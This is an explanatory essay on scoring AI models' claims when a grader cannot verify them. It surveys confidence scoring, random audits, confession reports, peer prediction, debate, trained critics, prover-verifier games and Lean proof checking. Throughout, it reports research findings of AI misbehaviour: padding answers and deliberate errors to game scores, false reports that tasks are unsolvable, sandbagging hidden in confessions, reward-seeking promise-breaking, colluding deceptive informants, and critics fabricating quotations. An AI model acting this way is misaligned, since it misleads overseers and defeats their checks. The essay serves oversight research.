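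Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, instead of using the all-or-nothing score. The model responded with true but less relevant statements. Each safe statement dilutes the effect of a contradicted one, so padding an answer can raise its score. But under the all-or-nothing score, a single false refutation reduces the whole answer's score to 0. This happens if a web page repeats a common error and the model corrects it.

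Another group had less success with the method. *Only Say What You Know* compares models on five sets of long answers, using a score that combines the share of claims that are supported with the number that are. Binary RAR raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.1, but that of Qwen3-8B only from 65.6 to 65.8.

The paper's own method did better, raising the Qwen3-8B average to 69.1, or 70.6 with a further stage of training. It labels a step of the model's reasoning as reliable only if web evidence supports enough of the claims in it, and it trains the model to leave unreliable steps out of the answer. It would label a step full of true but undocumented claims as unreliable. The method therefore improves the score partly by training the model to omit such claims, which Binary RAR tries to avoid.

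### Answering everything and stating a confidence

Che and colleagues, whose models abstained on questions they could still answer, propose training models without that option. The model answers every question and reports a confidence, *c*, between 0 and 1. When people use the model, the developer hides answers whose confidence is below Chow's threshold, and can change the threshold without retraining the model.

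Che and colleagues score the confidence *c* with the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that a model earns the most on average by reporting its real probability of being right. The score is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is 70% likely to be right and reports 0.7, it scores 0.91 when right and 0.51 when wrong, which averages 0.79. Claiming certainty would average 0.70, and reporting 0.5 would average 0.75.

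On its own, this score can reward deliberate errors. A model that answers wrongly on purpose and reports a confidence of 0 earns a full point, more than the 0.79 average for the honest answer above. Che and colleagues prevent this by adding a reward for correct answers. They prove that if this reward is worth more than 1 point, the model always gains by becoming more accurate. They used 2 points, which raises the honest answer's average to 2.19, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

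Che and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped answering under the penalty rule. With the new score, its coverage, the share of questions it would answer at deployment, rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These runs used a simple probe to read confidence from the model's internal activity. They did not test confidence that a model states in words, and the researchers limit their claims to grading by programs that check against known answers.

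If the grader misses some true claims, *Y* records its verdict rather than the truth. If unresolved claims count as wrong, the Brier score trains the model to report the chance that a claim will be confirmed, *pv*. For Wardere's memoir, with *p* at 0.99 and *v* at 0.3, the best report is about 0.3. A 50% confidence threshold for showing answers would then hide this one from users. The overseer would still be better off than with a silent model, because the answer would be on record. Anyone who knew *v* for that kind of claim could divide the reported 0.3 by *v* and recover the model's near certainty.

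The grader could instead score only the claims it confirms or refutes. This works if it settles true and false claims equally often, and the model then scores best by reporting a confidence of 0.99 for the memoir. But the hard-to-refute inventions described earlier are 20% likely to be true, and the grader confirms 6% of them and refutes 4%, so 60% of those it settles are true. Training on this score would therefore teach the model to report a confidence of 0.6 in claims that are probably false.

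If the grader never determines whether a certain kind of claim is true, the model gets no direct feedback on its confidence in those claims. Its stated confidence might still be accurate if what it learns on checkable questions carries over, but we can't tell from the scores whether that happens.

The method also needs a fixed list of questions. Neither part of the score can be negative, so a model writing a biography could raise its score by adding claims, including false ones with a stated confidence of 0. A developer could prevent this by asking separately about each fact, but would have to know which facts to ask about.

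### Auditing a random sample

Many unresolved claims could be checked but haven't been, and an overseer who can't investigate all of them could investigate a few at random. Suppose the grader sends each unresolved claim to an expert auditor with a probability of 5%. Unaudited claims score zero, and audited claims score twenty times the usual amount, so a true one earns 20 points and a false one loses 20.

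Multiplying each audited score by 20 makes up, on average, for auditing only 5% of claims. The memoir claim, at 99% likely to be true, earns 0.05 × 20 × (0.99 − 0.01), or 0.98. An invented claim that is 20% likely to be true earns 0.05 × 20 × (0.2 − 0.8), or −0.60. A perfect grader that checked every claim would give the same averages. The model therefore isn't penalized on average for stating obscure facts it knows, but is penalized for inventing claims, provided that the auditor can determine whether the claims are true.

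Niwa and colleagues paid their annotators $7.50 per claim. At that rate, checking 100,000 unresolved claims would cost $750,000, and auditing 5% of them would cost $37,500. But a real audit would need to be more thorough than the annotators' checks, which left 29% of the claims unresolved.

Auditing only one claim in twenty makes the scores noisier. The memoir claim now scores zero nineteen times out of twenty and ±20 otherwise, so the variance of its score is about 22 times what it would be under full checking. To estimate the average score for such claims to within about 0.1, a training program would need some 1,900 of them, and an auditor would have to check about 95. The overseer could reduce the noise by giving every unaudited claim the average audited score for claims of its kind, but then real and invented memoirs would get the same score unless the auditors' categories separated them.

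Auditing does much less without the scaling, as a model in Hochberg's *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) helps to show. In the model, AI agents may cheat on tasks, and the developer offers them a payment *r* for reporting that a task can't be solved. The developer checks a share σ of these reports and pays nothing for any it finds to be false. If the agent assigns probability *w* to the task being unsolvable, a report earns *r*[1 − σ(1 − *w*)] on average. An agent that knows it could solve the task has *w* = 0, so if the developer checks 5% of reports, a false report still earns 95% of the payment on average.

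Hochberg therefore relies on honest work earning a higher score than a false report when the agent can do the task. A factual claim has no such alternative. If a grader gave every unaudited claim 1 point by default, it would have to deduct more than 19 points for each false claim it caught to make a claim that was certain to be false lose points on average. Hochberg's model is also purely mathematical and assumes that the checks never make mistakes.

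More money and larger rewards don't help with uncheckable claims. Suppose the auditor confirms 90% of true claims like the memoir claim and counts the rest as wrong. The memoir claim then averages +0.78 after scaling. If the auditor can confirm none of them, it averages −1, as with the original strict grader. Scoring the auditor's unresolved cases as zero avoids penalizing the memoir claim, but it also leaves invented claims unpenalized. A model could also learn which subjects auditors can't check and invent claims only about those.

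### Rewarding honesty in a separate report

In December 2025 OpenAI described a method in which a model answers and then writes a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, judges whether its own answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Barak, Wu and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line, because the model can report itself and still keep the reward for its answer.

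Confessions could help with claims a grader cannot check. A model could admit that it made up a title, or disclose that it left out a book it believes is real. The overseer would then learn about the book even if the answer's grader punished any mention of it.

The judge has no answer key, so the method depends on honest confessions being easier to verify than the original task. In one example, Barak and colleagues suppose that a false confession fools the judge half the time. An honest confession then gets a higher reward on average if the judge can verify it more than half the time. In general, for honesty to be rewarded more, the judge has to accept the honest report more often than it would accept the most convincing lie.

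Barak and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and it learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions it scored became more accurate, eventually reaching nearly 100%. Even this judge could see the problem once a confession pointed to a particular sentence.

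In a later training run, Barak and colleagues looked at cases where the model had misbehaved. After training, it was more likely to admit failing an objective, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. One test, on deliberately poor performance, seemed to show the opposite. In most of those cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well. Confessions also failed more often when the original mistake came from real confusion.

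A commenter on the post objected that some failures would look fine to any human reader. If the model has learned to report what a person would conclude from the visible evidence, it will state in its confession that nothing is wrong, and checking that statement is as hard as checking the original answer. Such a model is the human simulator from the vault example. Another commenter replied that training mostly strengthens characters a model already contains, so an honest character might become dominant despite some bad scores. A third answered that training works well despite random errors but not when the errors are consistent. The experiments with faulty graders support that distinction.

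The objection is particularly strong for withheld knowledge. Suppose the judge has the same sources as the answer's grader and confirms that the memoir exists 30% of the time. The honest confession, "I left out a memoir that I believe exists", then passes 30% of the time, while the lie, "I left out nothing important", might pass 90% of the time because nothing looks missing. If the model does mention the memoir, the judge may even prefer a false confession that the model made up the title. Confessions are therefore more promising for exposing claims the model knows it invented than for recovering true claims that nobody can confirm.

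Training the report could also change the model's ordinary answers, because both come from the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest persona in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so rewarding the persona can't change those answers. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions later admitted hidden aims in other tests. This suggests that honesty might carry over to reports on subjects nobody scored, although admitting a hidden aim differs from disclosing an unverifiable fact.

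A model might also report honestly only because it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes tests on versions of a model from OpenAI's o3 series that held different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. A version from late in training broke its promises in 9% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task. If such a model knew that a judge couldn't recognize an honest report about some subject, its good behaviour on other subjects would be weak evidence that it was honest about that one.

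When training doesn't reward a model for admitting failures, however, how often it admits them can vary almost at random. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model on puzzles where it had to make a target number from four given numbers. The model already tended to report failed attempts, and the reward depended only on solving the puzzle. Across twenty repeated training runs, the resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

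Tiny differences were enough to cause this. In the most extreme case, ten runs continued from the same saved state, differing only in the random choice of later answers, and finished with admission rates between 11% and 88%. The cause is not specific to honesty. Use of a stock phrase, "Thanks for the question", became just as erratic when nothing determined when it should appear. When a marker in the prompt indicated when to use it, 19 of 20 models still did so perfectly at the end.

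Feng and colleagues halved the variation by anchoring the model to its original version whenever it failed a puzzle, but the model solved fewer puzzles. In separate programming experiments, they found that rewarding reports directly can restore them, but only while some still appear in the model's sampled answers, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. A developer who wants models to disclose claims they can't source would therefore have to start rewarding these disclosures before strict grading eliminates them.

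### Comparing informants

If nobody can check a claim, a grader can still compare what several informants say about it. Simple agreement is a poor standard because it rewards popular mistakes. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a subtler method, the Bayesian truth serum. According to Lehmann's (2024) review of such methods, it was meant for situations in which the objective truth is unknowable. Ordinary scoring rules need someone to observe the outcome. *Collective Revelation*, a paper on eliciting predictions from groups, explains that the truth serum replaces the outcome with predictions of other people's answers.

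Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. In Prelec's formula, this part of the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's actual share to its predicted share. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose a hundred people say whether Wardere has published a memoir and predict how many will say yes. On average they predict 15%, but 30% say yes. "Yes" scores log(30/15), or +0.69, and "no" scores log(70/85), or −0.19. The minority answer scores higher because people who have never heard of the book don't expect anyone to report it, while those who know of it also know that many others don't.

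The method has discouraged people from claiming knowledge they don't have. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalized anyone who claimed to recognize the made-up ones, and paying participants according to their scores made them more truthful. A related method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer from a crowd. According to MIT News, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote on questions that included general knowledge and medical diagnoses.

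Both methods need enough informed people to make the true answer more common than the group predicts. If only one person in a hundred knows about the memoir and the group predicts that 2% will answer "yes", then "yes" scores log(1/2), or −0.69. The truth serum can avoid penalizing knowledge that a minority shares, but it penalizes a lone expert much as a strict grader does.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies a similar idea, called peer prediction, to score language models' answers without knowing the correct one. Several models answer the same question. Another model estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the natural logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 10% to 20%, it scores 0.69.

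The reasoning is that a model that understands a problem can help predict what other models will say, including their mistakes. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same background beliefs, each does best by answering honestly as long as the others do. If their beliefs differ, the result holds approximately for a large and varied group.

To test peer prediction as a reward, Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge worked less well. They suggest that a weak expert has to rely heavily on the answers it reads, so a misleading one harms its predictions more visibly.

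The results are less encouraging for the claims that matter here. In mathematics and biology, average scores rose with accuracy (correlations of about 0.8). In the humanities, the two were almost unrelated, and in general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. This may be because knowing how to solve a problem helps predict the mistakes others will make, while knowing that a memoir exists doesn't help predict which title another model will make up.

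Collusion is a further weakness, since the theorem covers only a model that deceives alone. In one experiment with four models, the scores favoured honesty when one model was deceptive but favoured deception when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, the scores were more resistant and sometimes favoured honesty even when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues regard protection against collusion as an open problem. It could be severe in training, where the informants may be copies of one model that respond to the same incentives without communicating.

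Even honest informants can share an error. Models trained on the same web pages may all have learned the same false rumour, and each one's answer will then predict the others' very well. They may also share the same gaps, so a model that has learned a rare fact will look like an outlier. Informants with different training data would reduce both problems, but for an obscure claim there may be no second informant with the relevant knowledge.

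### Waiting for the outcome

Some claims that a grader cannot check now can be checked later. If a model gives an 80% probability that a law will pass by the end of next year, the grader can store the forecast and score it then. With a reward of one minus the Brier score, the forecast earns 0.96 if the law passes and 0.36 if it doesn't. The model has no reason to stay silent or to copy its grader's opinion, because the outcome determines the reward.

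Waiting for a forecast's outcome is awkward for training, because the developer may have replaced the model by then and would have to use the stored forecast to train its successor. A developer can avoid the wait by training a model only on older text and asking it to forecast events that have since happened. But those events are checkable, so the developer still has to rely on what Christiano calls transfer to more distant events.

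Waiting works best when the outcome is certain to be known by a set date. Many claims about the past have no such date, and later evidence may confirm a real memoir but will rarely refute an invented one. If the grader scored only the claims that such evidence settled, a model could again benefit from inventing claims. Lehmann lists long-term forecasting among the possible uses of the truth serum. The serum could provide a provisional score while the grader waits, but it would still be vulnerable to collusion and shared error.

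The table compares the proposals. None of the tests in the last column used claims that nobody could check.

| Proposal | True claims the grader can't confirm | Invented claims | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize only contradictions | Spared, unless the evidence is wrong | Never gain, but cost nothing if no source contradicts them | Chen and colleagues, on questions with web evidence |
| Score a stated confidence | Answer stays on record, but the confidence may be too low | Deterred where the grader settles enough falsehoods | Che and colleagues, with an answer key |
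| Audit a random sample | Spared if an auditor can settle them | Deterred if an auditor can settle them | Hochberg, a mathematical model of cheating |
| Reward a separate honest report | Disclosed only if the judge believes the disclosure more often than a denial | Often exposed, if the model knows it invented them | Barak and colleagues, on failures a judge could verify |
| Compare informants | Spared if enough informants share the knowledge | Deterred unless informants collude or share an error | Qiu and colleagues, on questions with known answers |
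| Wait for the outcome | Spared if the outcome arrives | Deterred if refutations arrive as reliably as confirmations | None described here |

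## Can the range of checkable claims be widened?

A better scoring rule works around a grader's limits, but overseers could also try to reduce those limits so that the grader confirms more true claims and *v* rises. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to let a weaker overseer judge a stronger AI system, usually with help from other AI systems. It includes training on easy cases and asking for confessions. Other methods, such as debate, AI critics, training for readable solutions and formal proof, are meant to make the claim itself easier to check.

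Researchers usually judge these methods by how well they catch false claims, but a grader that rejects everything catches every false claim and has a *v* of zero. Theorists therefore want a method to be both sound, meaning that false claims lose, and complete, meaning that an honest defender of a true claim can win. Completeness matters more for the knowledge that a strict grader penalizes, though experimenters have measured it less carefully. Most of their results are about how accurate judges are, which is only indirect evidence about whether models withhold what they know.

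### How a debate works

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a code change too long for the judge to review.

One AI, the author, writes a code change, and another, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves differently. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that it describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up which version is installed.

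A true claim can win a debate because each attack on it leads to a smaller question, and the judge can eventually settle one in its favour. Debate can therefore settle claims that haven't been checked yet, but only if it reaches something the judge can check. If one AI says that Hibo Wardere published a memoir and cites a library catalogue, the judge can look there. If the judge has no access to any record of the book, the two AIs can only contradict each other, which doesn't help the judge decide.

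### True claims with fragile arguments

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a false claim can go unrefuted because nobody can find the flaw in the argument for it, even when the judge can answer every small question. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know that the argument is flawed, but the honest one doesn't know which range to challenge.

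Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover picks a claim whose estimate it considers too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question a person can answer. The prover earns points for correctly saying whether the estimate was too high or too low, and more points for larger errors.

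Suppose the prover hides one false statement among ten and neither side can tell which it is. The estimator gives each statement a 10% chance of being false. The statement the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding flaws.

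An estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover, by giving low probabilities to many of its statements. The method guarantees that a true claim can win only if the argument for it is stable, which means that small doubts about the supporting claims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If every workable argument for a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim, because it can't tell such an argument from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this cost for the sake of safety. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

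The number ρ measures stability. If each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that holds if most of the 99 papers in a field support it. If an AI lists two thirds of the papers as supporting the claim, ρ is about 4. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the listed papers must not support it, so an opponent who checks ten of them at random has a 94% chance of finding one that doesn't.

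If the AI says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would reverse the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent can win by showing that an argument is this sensitive. They consider this a natural restriction, since nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on fifty imprecise judgments all being right. But the claim may still be true, and the AI defending it may know that it is.

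By the same definition, a chain of 100 steps that fails if any step fails has a ρ of 100. Splitting the chain in half lowers ρ to 2, but reaching a single step takes seven rounds of halving, and the opponent then needs about 2⁷, or 128, attempts to be likely to find the flaw. That is no better than checking every step. Li and colleagues prove that no set of rules can avoid this problem if it uses human judgment only for verdicts on particular questions. Debate therefore suits claims with many independent pieces of evidence, such as a well-documented event, but works poorly for long arguments that one wrong step can ruin.

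### What judges make of debates

The theory assumes that the judge answers the last question correctly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people judge debates on subjects they know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

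After the debate, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It did not rise with consultancy, in which a single AI argued for one of the statements and answered questions. If these people had been graders who gave a point to the statement they chose and took one from the statement they rejected, the true statement would have averaged −0.17 before the debate and +0.15 after it. Debate would therefore have made speaking, rather than silence, the best policy for an honest model. However, 57.6% is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

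Developers mostly train models with AI judges, and debate had mixed effects on those judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were similar, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones, even when the correct judges had been more confident. The pattern reversed on diverse panels. A panel of copies of one model may therefore be bad at recognizing a fact that only a few of the copies know.

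The way a debater argues can also change the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave 369 people debates about detective puzzles, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening points. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick might have less effect. A model trained on the verdicts of such judges could still learn to pad its arguments, even when its claim is true.

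Weak judges may do better when AIs cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two AI consultants work together to find and resolve their disagreements. Judges did better with the cooperative format in 10 of 12 conditions. The advantage was consistent for weak judges, while stronger judges could make good use of debate.

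### Critics that object to sound work

A simpler method is to have one AI write an answer and another review it. Whether this helps true claims depends a good deal on the reward the reviewer gets for objecting.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used critics that had no special training and could either agree or disagree with answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known solutions. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers it rejected stayed roughly the same. The critics erred mostly by approving wrong answers and seldom by inventing faults. After one critique, further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

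The other two pairings showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers itself much less often when it had a critic. With OpenAI's gpt-oss models, 67% to 82% of the judge's correct verdicts included its own check of the answer when there was no critic, compared with 16% to 31% when there was one.

Elasky and colleagues regard accepting a wrong answer as the worse error, because rejecting a right one "only" withholds a reward. That is reasonable if the model has to answer, but less so if a rejected answer loses points and the model may abstain. Suppose a judge confirms 80% of true answers and the penalty is 3. The model should then answer if it is at least 94% sure. If a critic persuades the judge to reject a quarter of the true answers it would have confirmed, the confirmation rate *v* falls to 0.6, and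 abstaining scores better however confident the model is.

Training can reward a critic for casting doubt on a correct solution. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A critic may therefore receive nothing for admitting that a correct solution is correct, but 0.25 if it raises doubts that win it two of the eight votes.

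The critic's behaviour changed accordingly. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. With a weakened judge, it made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem. If the solver was about as accurate in those runs as at the start of the main ones, slightly below the judge's own 66%, the judge must have rejected most of the correct solutions, which would put its *v* close to zero.

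Limiting each critique to 150 words or fewer kept the game balanced. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with an answer key. More importantly, accuracy held up as training went on. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks in the judge's voice, and eventually did so in nearly every solution. But the word limit also stops a critic from explaining a subtle point, which could matter most for an unfamiliar truth. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether for or against a solution. The critic learned this only slowly, although it could learn to recognize correct solutions when that was its only task. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too erratic.

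### Testing critics on known errors

To test whether a critic's objections are genuine, researchers need some solutions with known errors and some with none. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides both kinds in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts confirmed which solutions were right and described or located the errors in most of the others. The models then had two tasks, saying whether a solution was flawed and naming the flaw.

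The table shows the best model's results where a human expert was available for comparison. The F1 scores measure how well the model or expert separated correct solutions from flawed ones. In the row without F1 scores, every argument supported a correct verdict on a program with wrong reasons.

| Material | F1, best model | F1, experts | Flaws named, best model | Flaws named, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
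| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Right verdict, wrong reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| US law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, already matched or beat the experts on most of the material, though another AI model judged whether they had named the right flaw. But a model that was good at detecting an error could be poor at identifying it. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaws. An overseer who only counts correct verdicts would miss this difference. It matters for true claims because a critic that can't say what is wrong with a flawed solution may be relying on features that correct solutions can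 also have, such as an unusual method.

F1 also doesn't separate the error that matters most here, rejecting right solutions, from the error of approving flawed ones. The science set contains 191 right solutions and 191 flawed ones, and the best model scored 0.80. A critic would get that score if it approved every right solution and half of the flawed ones, or if it caught every flaw but rejected a third of the right solutions. With a penalty of 3, a model graded by the second critic would do best to say nothing, since *v* would be about 0.67. Researchers can use the same material to count the two kinds of error separately, and anyone who plans to use a critic in training should do so.

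### Writing for a weaker checker

Overseers can also train the model to write answers that a weak grader can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a capable model called the prover writes solutions, and a weaker one called the verifier estimates how likely each is to be right. The prover is trained both to write correct solutions and, in a "sneaky" role, to write wrong solutions that look right. A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward is higher for those the verifier rates higher. Training on the sneaky prover's solutions should make the verifier harder to fool.

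The solutions became easier to check, but the prover was less accurate than it would have been if trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. It is the closest measured case of a model giving fewer correct answers because it was trained to satisfy a weak checker.

Training can favour a less accurate method even though the honest prover never earns more for a wrong answer than for a right one. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point plus the verifier's rating, a wrong one earns nothing, and the prover has two methods. The clever method is right 95% of the time, but the verifier can't follow it and rates it 0.3. The plodding method is right 80% of the time and is rated 0.9. The clever method averages 1.24 points and the plodding one 1.52, so training favours the plodding method, which is wrong four times as often.

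It is unclear whether this happened in the experiment. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) attributes the tax to using a single model for two goals, being correct and being checkable, and suggests that the prover's lack of private reasoning before writing its solution could be another main cause. An answer key also protected the prover, because a correct solution that the verifier rated poorly still scored higher than a wrong one. A grader of unresolved claims has no such key. The loss of accuracy also doesn't show that the prover still knew the better answers, so the tax isn't evidence of suppression in the strict sense.

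The same paper tries to remove the tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem and receives no further training. The other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check. In the experiments, solutions became easier to read without loss of accuracy, although the paper leaves measurements with human readers to future work. Leaving the first model untrained also means that a weak verifier can't train knowledge out of it. If the translator drops something, an overseer can still find it in the original solution. But a translator can only make an argument clearer, and a remembered fact, such as the title of a memoir, may have no argument behind it.

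### Proofs that a computer can check

Long arguments that fail if any step fails are hard to settle by debate, but in mathematics a computer can check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use the language Lean for this. Every proof in Lean must pass a check by its kernel, a small program at the centre of the system.

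On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than twenty years of full-time work to read at ten seconds a line. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

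They had checked four things. The hypothesis was stated as it is in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in number theory had examined that statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that the kernel had accepted all 175,187 parts of the code, and that one of the independent checkers accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

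This is the clearest success in widening the range of checkable claims. Christiano worried that people who reject whatever they can't understand would lose much of what AI could do for them. Here, people could accept the proof without understanding it or trusting its author. The kernel checks unfamiliar steps the same way it checks familiar ones, so obscurity doesn't count against a claim. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to others explaining the proof's new ideas.

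Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, although Breitner had seen none try unless someone asked it to. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. This guarantees only soundness, which a checker that rejected everything would also have. In practice, a wrongful rejection does little harm, because the author can run a different checker.

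The more serious false negatives affect mathematics that nobody has formalized. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and only about 45% came with any Lean code. A grader that accepted only formal proofs would have rejected all the rest, including any that were correct. Three of those were wrong because of a sign error, so some caution would have been justified. The number of such rejections should fall as formal proofs take less work. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about twenty work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

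### Whether the statement says what was meant

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Because of this small slip, a grader that used this version would always reject a model's correct proof of the real theorem.

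The opposite mistake is to give a paper more credit than its proof deserves. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that the post counts as having Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code proved more than that, but someone who read only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code verified the main result.

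Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained it. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The best evidence that they are right is that the theorem can be proved from them, since a badly misstated theorem would probably be false.

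### Claims that no proof can settle

A proof checker works because the file contains everything that bears on the theorem, whereas the evidence for a historical claim lies outside the file. A computer could confirm that if a certain catalogue entry is genuine and the catalogue lists only published books, then Wardere published a memoir. Someone would still have to judge whether those premises are true, because the computer would not detect a forged or mistaken record. If no record survives, the computer has no premises to start from, even if the memoir existed and the model was trained on it.

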